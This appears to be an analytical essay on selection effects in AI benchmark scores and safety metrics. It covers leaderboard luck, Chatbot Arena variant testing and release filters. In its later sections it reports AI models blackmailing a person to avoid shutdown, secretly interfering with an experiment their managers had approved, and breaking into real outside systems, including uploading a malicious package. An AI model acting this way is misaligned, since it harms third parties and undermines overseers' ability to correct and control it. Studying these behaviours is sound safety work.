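Repeated lifetimes are much more informative than single ones. If each town restores failed lamps to exactly their original condition, half of all repaired lamps in the town with identical lamps last more than a year, however long they lasted the first time. In the town with mixed lamps, a long first lifetime suggests a sturdy lamp. Among lamps there that first lasted more than one year, two-thirds last more than a year after repair. Among those that first lasted more than ten years, 92 per cent do. Proschan's study of air conditioners had repeated lifetimes because it recorded many intervals between failures for each airplane.

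Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that repeated spells remove the need for assumptions about the average or the tails of the hidden differences, as long as the length of one spell doesn't affect the next. This condition can easily fail. Two years of unemployment may make it harder for a person to find work the next time, and then the two spells would be related even if everyone had started out the same. Honoré showed that earlier results with observed variables can be extended to this case, but the proof that no such assumptions are needed covers only spells that don't influence one another.

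Data on two spells per person can also show that the model is wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used pairs of observations from the labour market and from price changes to test the assumption that a hazard is a personal factor multiplied by a common curve. They rejected it, though they considered it a convenient way to represent the data. If individual hazards differ in shape as well as level, there may be no single "true" decline to separate from selection.

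Each genus has only one lifetime, so researchers cannot compare repeated lifetimes of the same genus. The conference abstract *Selection by Differential Persistence Among Animal Genera Quantified Using the Paleobiology Database* uses the lifespans of extinct animal genera to look for selection through persistence, and predicts that a group's chance of extinction should fall as it gets older. Such a fall would fit selection through persistence, but it could occur because fragile genera disappear first or because each genus becomes hardier with age. Palaeontologists could try to separate these explanations using an observed trait, such as how widely a genus had spread in its early years. They would have to assume that the trait changed the risk of extinction by the same factor for every genus at every age, and that it was unrelated to any hidden differences between genera.

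## How much of the rise in top AI benchmark scores is selection?

Leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), are a good place to measure how much selection adds to an apparent gain. A model can take the same test again, or a new one, whereas the lifetime of an extinct genus cannot be repeated. Every model on a benchmark also faces the same tasks, and some organisers publish the result of each task.

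### How much of the leader's score is luck

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for 14 leaderboards, how much of the rise in top scores is selection. ("SOTA", short for "state of the art", is the usual label for a record score.) Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each entry is a language model, often with software that helps it work on the code. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two tied for first place with 79.2 per cent.

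The 500 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the organisers might have chosen. With a different 500, the same entry would typically do a point or two better or worse, since the standard error of its score is 1.8 points. The winner's curse therefore applies to the entry in first place. To estimate its size, Xu and colleagues treat the 500 tasks as a stand-in for the full range of tasks:

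1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, returning each one to the pool after drawing it, so that some can come up twice.
2. Rescore all 173 entries on this smaller set and find the new leader.
3. Subtract the new leader's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the smaller set. This difference is positive on average, because an entry tends to lead when the smaller set happens to suit it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
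5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less effect on 500 tasks than on 268.

For the two leaders the result is 0.9 points, which lowers their score to 78.3 per cent.

Each draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, which preserves the luck they share. An unusually easy task, for example, raises every entry's score, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If 13 equally good entries had independent luck, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high.

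The method draws smaller sets because the gaps between close rivals on the full 500 tasks are partly luck. If each draw contained 500 tasks, the method would treat too much of those gaps as real, and the current leader would win too often. In a smaller set, scores vary enough by luck to change the order of rivals that are nearly equal. But very small sets also hide real gaps, so 268 tasks (500 to the power 0.9) is a compromise.

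In the same draws, the two leaders came first only 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the time, and the entry in third place came first 26.4 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't reliably put in order. They based this group on ranges that contain 80 per cent of an entry's ranks across the draws. With 99 per cent ranges, the group grows to 29 entries.

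In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which luck inflated the leaders' score in February 2026. Many of the new records may therefore reflect little more than a lucky sample. But the luck doesn't add up across records, because each new leader's score includes only its own luck. If the scores of the year's first and last leaders were both 0.9 points too high, the rise between them would still be correct.

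The correction varies a lot between benchmarks. These are six of the 14:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
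| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The corrections range from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test, and seven of the 14 exceed one point. The two largest are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The top model's lead also matters. The telecom test has only 114 tasks, but one model is clearly ahead, so luck has little influence on which model ranks first.

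### How far to trust the correction

Xu and colleagues checked their method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then rescored the same models on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. (Both figures are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks makes luck about 1.4 times as large.)

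They also simulated benchmarks that resemble SWE-bench Verified, but with known true scores for every model. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.21. The correction helped less with individual scores, reducing the typical error in a single winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

The proof behind the method assumes that models come in groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Real models don't fit this assumption, so the correction can be too large. If there are only two models, and one solves 60 per cent of tasks and the other 50, the better one almost always wins. The true inflation is then less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracts about 0.18. If they instead solve 50.5 and 50 per cent, the worse one wins 43 per cent of the time. The inflation is then about 1.2 points, and the correction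 removes most of it.

The method also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, but tasks from the same GitHub project may be similar. Allowing for this made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The correction was between 1.12 and 1.20 points under three ways of drawing the tasks, slightly above the main estimate.

More seriously, the correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks. It treats each model's published answers as fixed, although a second run might produce different ones. It also can't account for versions that a developer tested but never published.

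### Twenty-seven variants before one release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden attempts on Chatbot Arena, which had become the most influential leaderboard for chatbots. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers, LMArena, convert the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their head-to-head votes, excluding ties.

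Companies could also test unreleased models there under code names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,800 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Twenty-seven named Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten named Google. Another 16 Meta models appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Models' answers about who made them aren't always reliable, but most of Meta's gave the same answer many times. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second. It did not have to reveal the other models' scores.

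Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they used the company's access to run two small experiments. First they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so the 17-point gap between the copies is ordinary noise, but it shows that a company could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. The 38-point gap between the different versions could be partly luck and partly a real difference, and a single pair isn't enough to separate the two.

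The researchers also simulated how much a company gains by picking the best of many variants. The gain was about 100 points in the version that LMArena criticised. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one line in a summary still has the old figure.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure because it came from a simulation that drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and an arbitrary variance. The variance determines the size of the gain, so the result is not evidence about the real leaderboard. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain shrinks towards zero as visitors cast new votes on the released model.

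The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the more basic objection that the simulation mixes real differences between a company's variants with noise. If the variants really differ, picking the best one gives users a better model, which is what a benchmark is for, so only the part of the gain due to noise is a bias.

The two sides differ little on how much noise alone inflates the top score. In an appendix to the revised paper, Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points, and that the best of 50 identical variants would score about 18 points too high. They approximate the expected maximum as √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. The exact value for 50 variants is 2.25, which gives an inflation of 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. A model with a 14-point lead should win about 52 per cent of votes.

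The larger figures come from assuming that the variants differ in quality. One of the paper's examples gives their true scores a standard deviation of 20 points. Take 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| 27 variants | Winner's score above the average variant | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| True scores vary, standard deviation 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants really differ, the gain from selection is larger but hardly any of it is luck, because the votes are precise enough to pick out a better variant. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that it doesn't vanish however many people vote. This is correct about the gain, but what remains is the part that voters would notice. (The spread of 20 points is an illustration. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much the 27 variants differed.)

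The criticism is stronger when applied to comparisons between companies. A company that tries 27 variants can outrank a company that builds better models on average but submits only one. The ranking may still be right for someone choosing between the two released models, but mislead an investor who wants to know which company is better at building them. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and concluded that LMArena had told only some providers about the option. LMArena answered that any provider can submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, so private testing was no secret. But it also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the published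 rules had not made this clear.

LMArena disputed other figures too. It said open models made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard, not the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the lower one left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. LMArena also replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so there was no evidence of a meaningful difference.

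### Models that are good at winning votes

If a model has learned to please voters without becoming more useful, collecting new votes won't correct its score, because new voters will tend to favor the same traits.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that people could download. More votes on the customised model would only have given a more precise score for a model that the public didn't have.

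Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer might gain by training on Arena conversations. They trained three copies of a small model, with none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples coming from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, their win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent). LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed list of questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting better at another.

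### Retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. They counted a model as silently retired if it averaged ten or fewer contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Retirement affected 80 per cent of proprietary models and nearly 90 per cent of open ones.

Removing weak models raises the average score of those still active, a composition effect, but it can't directly raise the top score. It can distort the ranking indirectly, because the scoring method compares models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents. This comparison depends on the questions staying similar, but on Chatbot Arena they came to include more mathematics, coding and languages other than English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one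 model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the final ranking. The simulation shows that such an error is possible, but doesn't measure its size on the real leaderboard.

Even without retirements, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that dropping 0.003 per cent of matches can change which model comes first. They searched for the most influential matches to drop, so dropping the same number at random would be much less likely to change first place.

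### What has changed since 2025

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The organisation, now called Arena, published a new policy on 30 April 2026 under the title *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Any model that a company tested anonymously and then released now gets a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the company tested, but the policy does not specify how many votes are enough. A company that wants a score at launch through early access on Arena must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This addresses the problem with the customised Llama 4 model. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

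Arena has not adopted the two main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish the scores of all variants and to limit the number tested at once, for example to three. Under a later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests as of the site's second anniversary, compared with more than 400 public models.

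How quickly fresh votes remove the luck depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a variant has 3,000 votes from before its release, and luck has raised its score by 11 points. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to these, about 6.6 points of luck remain. If it drops the old votes, none of that luck remains. Arena doesn't specify in its policy which it does. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it updated one model's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards, though the entry gives no reason.

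### How these effects compare with the whole rise

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best score was 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) gives that model's score as 74.2 per cent, a rise of 66 points. The largest correction for luck on any of the 14 leaderboards was 3.86 points, on a test with 50 tasks.

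Suppose a million models each had an 8 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, with every answer independent of the others. The best of the million would score about 11 per cent. To reach 74.2 per cent by luck, developers would need more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ such models.

The newer score isn't quite comparable with the old one, because it was achieved with tools such as web search. Tools account for only a small part of the rise, judging by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a page of notes on its test results. A model that can search the web might also simply find the answers. In that test the evaluators blocked websites known to discuss the exam and counted an answer as wrong if they confirmed that the model had taken it from such a source. Neither these measures nor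 a correction for luck would catch answers that were already in the training data.

A growing number of attempts could also have raised the top score, as in sport, but that would not have made the typical new model any better. The other recent models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 57.2 and 67.7 per cent with tools. Even the lowest score is seven times the best score of early 2025. These models aren't a random sample, because all of them are leading models that passed their developers' own filters. But it is very unlikely that they would all score so far above the old record if the process that produces models had not changed.

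Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 90 per cent margins around leading models' scores are typically 3 to 5 points wide from end to end, so picking the best of ten equally good models would inflate the top score by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points. As on SWE-bench Verified, this inflation doesn't build up from year to year. The inflation could grow as more models compete, but a thousand equally good models with independent errors in their scores would only roughly double it.

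Luck matters much more for which model is in the lead. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, reports that the record passed from one lab to another 12 times while the top score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174. In one of these changes, in March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and overtook OpenAI's o1, which had 142.7. Their margins of error overlap, so o1 may have been the better model. Two weeks later OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1, 10 points above o1-mini, the leading reasoning model of seven months earlier. Even after allowing for both models' margins of error, that gap is more than 7 points.

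## Can release decisions make AI safety metrics look better than they are?

Published safety figures, like leaderboard scores, come from a selected group, because they mostly describe models that a developer has decided to release. The usual figure is the *violation rate*, the share of test conversations or tasks in which a model breaks the stated rules, for instance by helping a user commit fraud. If developers hold back, retrain or drop the worst-behaved candidates, this *release filter* will give the public models a lower violation rate than the candidates had on average.

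Many candidate models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models" that it doesn't intend to release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Mills's account came from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

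Neither report shows that the unreleased models break rules more often. Anthropic described Model 2 as part of its normal research, not as a model that had failed a test. If a developer drops candidates for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, such as running costs, the public models are still a fair sample for measuring violations. Selection could even make the public figures look worse if developers release their most capable candidates and those candidates also take more risks.

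### How a stricter filter creates a trend

Suppose that the violation rates of a developer's candidates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 per cent, and that this never changes. The developer measures every candidate exactly and releases those below a cutoff *c*. If *m* is the mean of all candidates, the released models average

*m* − *c*/(e^(*c*/*m*) − 1).

| Cutoff | Average of released models | Share of candidates that pass | Candidates needed per release |
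|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 4.2% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 18% | 5.5 |

If the developer tightens the cutoff with each generation, the public sees the average violation rate fall by nine-tenths, even though the developer has not learned to train a safer model and the average candidate is no safer than before.

A filter that stays the same can't do this. With a cutoff of 5 per cent in every generation, the released models average 2.3 per cent in every generation. The filter makes the level too low as a guide to the candidates, but it doesn't create a trend among new releases. (The average over all models on sale could still fall for a while as older, unfiltered ones retired.)

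Like a stricter cutoff, a growing number of candidates can produce a downward trend if the developer releases only the best one. The lowest of *n* exponential rates with mean *m* averages *m*/*n*, so if *m* is 10 per cent, the released model averages 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent with 2, 4 and then 8 candidates. A wider spread among candidates can also lower the released model's rate. If the developer releases the best of five candidates whose rates are normally distributed with a mean of 10 per cent, the released model averages 7.7 per cent when the standard deviation is 2 points. It averages 5.3 per cent when the standard deviation is 4 points, perhaps because the developer is experimenting more boldly.

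Users benefit from the filter because the models they get really do break fewer rules. But the developer's own staff may work with the models that weren't released. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and its staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data.

In 2026 the filter became stricter, at least for hacking ability. OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When the company was ready to release Astra broadly, it planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So a developer can also release a model while withholding some of its abilities.

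### Do developers have enough candidates?

At the strictest cutoff in the example, the developer needs about 5.5 candidates for each release. Developers can easily produce that many. Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, but a developer can make many versions from one such run by varying the later, cheaper stages of training. Meta was testing at least 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

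The spread of violation rates among candidates matters more than the number of candidates. An exponential distribution is very wide, so almost one candidate in ten has a violation rate below 1 per cent. Versions that share most of their training may be much more alike. If their rates instead followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points, only about one in 32,000 would be below 2 per cent, and a developer who required that rate would have nothing to release. Outsiders don't know how many candidates there were or how much their rates varied.

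Luck in the developer's own tests can add to the effect. If five candidates all have a true violation rate of 10 per cent, and the developer tests each in 200 conversations, the best will score about 7.5 per cent. An outside audit can expose a lucky score like this one, but it can't expose a strict filter.

### An audit of successive models

An outside audit in 2026 tested several generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The auditors broke Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how its Claude models should behave, into 205 testable rules. They tested each rule with Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model plays the user and pressures the tested model for up to 30 turns. Other AI models then reviewed the suspicious conversations. The auditors tested OpenAI's models in much the same way against OpenAI's published rules.

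| Model | Rules | Conversations | Confirmed violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's | 200 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 205 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's | 205 | 4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's | 197 | 23 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's | 197 | 10 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI's | 206 | 8 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning effort | OpenAI's | 197 | 7 | 3.6% |
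| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | OpenAI's | 197 | 14 | 7.1% |

(One paragraph of the audit gives lower figures for the three GPT-5 models, 3.0, 2.4 and 1.5 per cent, which don't match its own counts.)

The fall in violations within the GPT-5 series could easily be luck. GPT-5 had ten violations and GPT-5.2 had seven, a difference of 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so whether the chart shows a fall also depends on which version of GPT-5.2 it includes. The earlier fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is better supported, at 2.4 standard errors.

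The violation rate fell 13 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, nearly five standard errors, which is too much to be chance. But a release filter could produce a fall that large. Suppose the candidates for all three generations had the same exponential distribution of violation rates, with a mean of 15 per cent. If Anthropic had released any candidate in the first generation, only those below about 18 per cent in the second, and only those below about 4 per cent in the third, the released models would average 15, 7.3 and 2 per cent. Even the strictest threshold would require only about four candidates per release.

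This is unlikely to be the full explanation. The auditors tested two rival models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, against Anthropic's rules and found violation rates of 12.4 and 15.0 per cent. Both models had passed their own developers' release filters, yet they did about as badly as Sonnet 4. A general filter against bad behaviour is therefore not enough to produce a low violation rate on these rules. Anthropic must have either trained its models towards the rules or selected them using criteria close to the rules.

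The kinds of failure that remained also suggest that the improvement came from training rather than from release decisions. The constitution clearly forbids giving in to repeated pressure after first refusing, and the newest Claude models no longer did this. They still failed where its requirements conflict. For example, Claude is supposed not to deny being an AI, but also to follow most instructions from the business that deploys it, and some businesses in the test told it to pose as a human employee. Training on clear rules would produce this pattern, while a filter on the overall violation rate would have no particular tendency to. The evidence is limited, because Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6 had only 11 violations between them.

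Some of the gain may be specific to this kind of test. Anthropic developed Petri and may have trained its newer models more on similar conversations. With a different tool, which searches for short prompts that reliably trigger a failure, the auditors found that every Claude model they tested tended to invent data and citations, a problem Petri had mostly missed.

### The blackmail test

The largest fall is in a test that Anthropic published in 2025. A model with access to a company's email learns that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in up to 96 per cent of runs. Since Claude Opus 4.5, the rate has been zero or close to it.

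A release filter is a poor explanation for a fall this large. It could produce the fall only if some candidates nearly always blackmailed and others almost never did, and something in their training must then have caused that difference. Like the admission rule in Sober's classroom example, the filter would explain which candidates reached the public, but not why those candidates behave well.

Training on the test is a more serious possibility, and it happened with two models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, and a chart of blackmail rates would show hardly any difference between it and Opus 4.5 or the two 4.6 models, which did not have this training. In situations far from the training scenarios, however, Sonnet 4.5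 still misbehaved far more often than those models.

The researchers also ran experiments that show how much of the fall can be real. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different additional training, then measured how often each copy took the harmful option, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Harmful choices |
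|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, answered with the right action | 15% |
| The same, but the answers also discuss values and ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

No release decision was made between these measurements, and every copy started out the same, so the differences come from the training. The fifth row is the most informative because its examples are quite unlike the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The set was also 28 times smaller than the one in the row above, but the copy trained on it did best on a broader assessment of bad behaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test could lower the test score without reducing misbehaviour on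 measures they had kept separate. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

The researchers tried many sets of training data, so luck may have slightly improved the best results, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 22 per cent to 1 per cent. It is less clear how far the results apply to the models people use, because most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about larger ones. The test has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on text about it. For their experiments, the researchers chose models whose initial training predated its publication. They present the zero for Opus 4.5 as a result on their current tests, not a guarantee of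 safety.

Selection and real change are also hard to separate in these experiments. Trying many training recipes and keeping the best one selects among recipes. If Anthropic starts its next model from the winning recipe, new candidates will be better on average before any are rejected, which makes this sequential selection with memory. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has used the new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so at least part of the fall in the public series probably comes from a change in the training process.

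### A forty-fold gain in safeguards

Companies also try to stop people from misusing a model, for example by training it to refuse and by monitoring what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its experts try to get past these safeguards and records how long they need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later system's, about 40 times as long.

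The comparison covers only two systems, from a programme that had studied more than 30, and only requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The choice of pair alone can produce a large ratio. Suppose the time needed varies between systems by a typical factor of three, with no trend. The strongest of 15 newer systems will then typically take about 45 times as long as the weakest of 15 older ones. The institute doesn't say that it chose the pair this way, but two systems aren't enough to show the typical improvement.

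Several companies had added new layers of defence, including systems that monitor conversations as they happen, which is separate evidence of real change. The institute attributes differences between systems mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences. It found little relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The 40-fold figure therefore shows what a determined company could achieve in one area. Progress elsewhere was much slower, some recent systems still had weak defences, and the experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

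A release filter probably contributed little to this result. If a company holds a model back until its safeguards are ready, it has improved the safeguards.

### Failures that the old tests missed

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. In simulated workplaces, models secretly altered code, helped to conceal a fraud, mislabelled data and coached people to disclose confidential information.

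In one scenario, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that its managers then approve. The researchers ran this 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail test, did this in 8 runs. The next three Opus models did it in 13, 2 and 5 runs, so the models did not improve steadily.

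The search for failures is also a kind of selection, so these results don't show that models have got worse. The researchers kept the scenarios in which models misbehaved, and they refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that makes it fail. The sample is also small, and a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

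Old tests and reports of new failures have opposite biases. Scores on an old test tend to improve over time, partly because developers know about the test and train against the behaviour it measures. Reports of new failures make models look bad because researchers don't publish the cases where models pass. Neither is a random sample of what models do in ordinary use.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that the exercises were simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

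Two of the four models, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, were outside any public series. The other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were released publicly, so they had passed the release filter. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

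Other developers had similar trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests, most of them by Mythos 5.

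All this can happen even when the violation rate is low. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four, which involved seven runs. But very few of those transcripts put a model in a comparable situation. If one task in 100,000 creates such a situation and the model then misbehaves 80 per cent of the time, its violation rate from this cause is 0.0008 per cent. A test with a few hundred conversations would almost certainly miss the problem.

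When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. This difference may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic built the scenario around Mythos 5's worst behaviour, and we would expect most other models to do better on it. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

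Anthropic has better evidence of improvement from a separate test of *biased reasoning*, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with a task. Anthropic kept this test out of training. Rates of biased reasoning have generally fallen from one production model to the next, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have the lowest. Adding more training exercises about good behaviour reduced the rate, which suggests that the training itself helped. But the decline across models was uneven. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on the behaviours involved, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

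### Predicting behaviour from real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method that avoids several of these problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave by letting it answer real users' messages before release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying information.
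2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method uses messages from ordinary use, so nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble. It is also harder for a model to recognise as a test. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones.

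They applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error was 21-fold, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

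Release decisions may only require knowing whether a problem will become more or less common. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, got 7 of 13 right, barely better than chance. Those prompts come from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and this selection can bias the results. Because of regression toward the mean, even an unchanged model would tend to do better when retested on prompts chosen because it had failed on them.

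But overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it was closer for 8. It is therefore useful mainly for rates that change substantially, though nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

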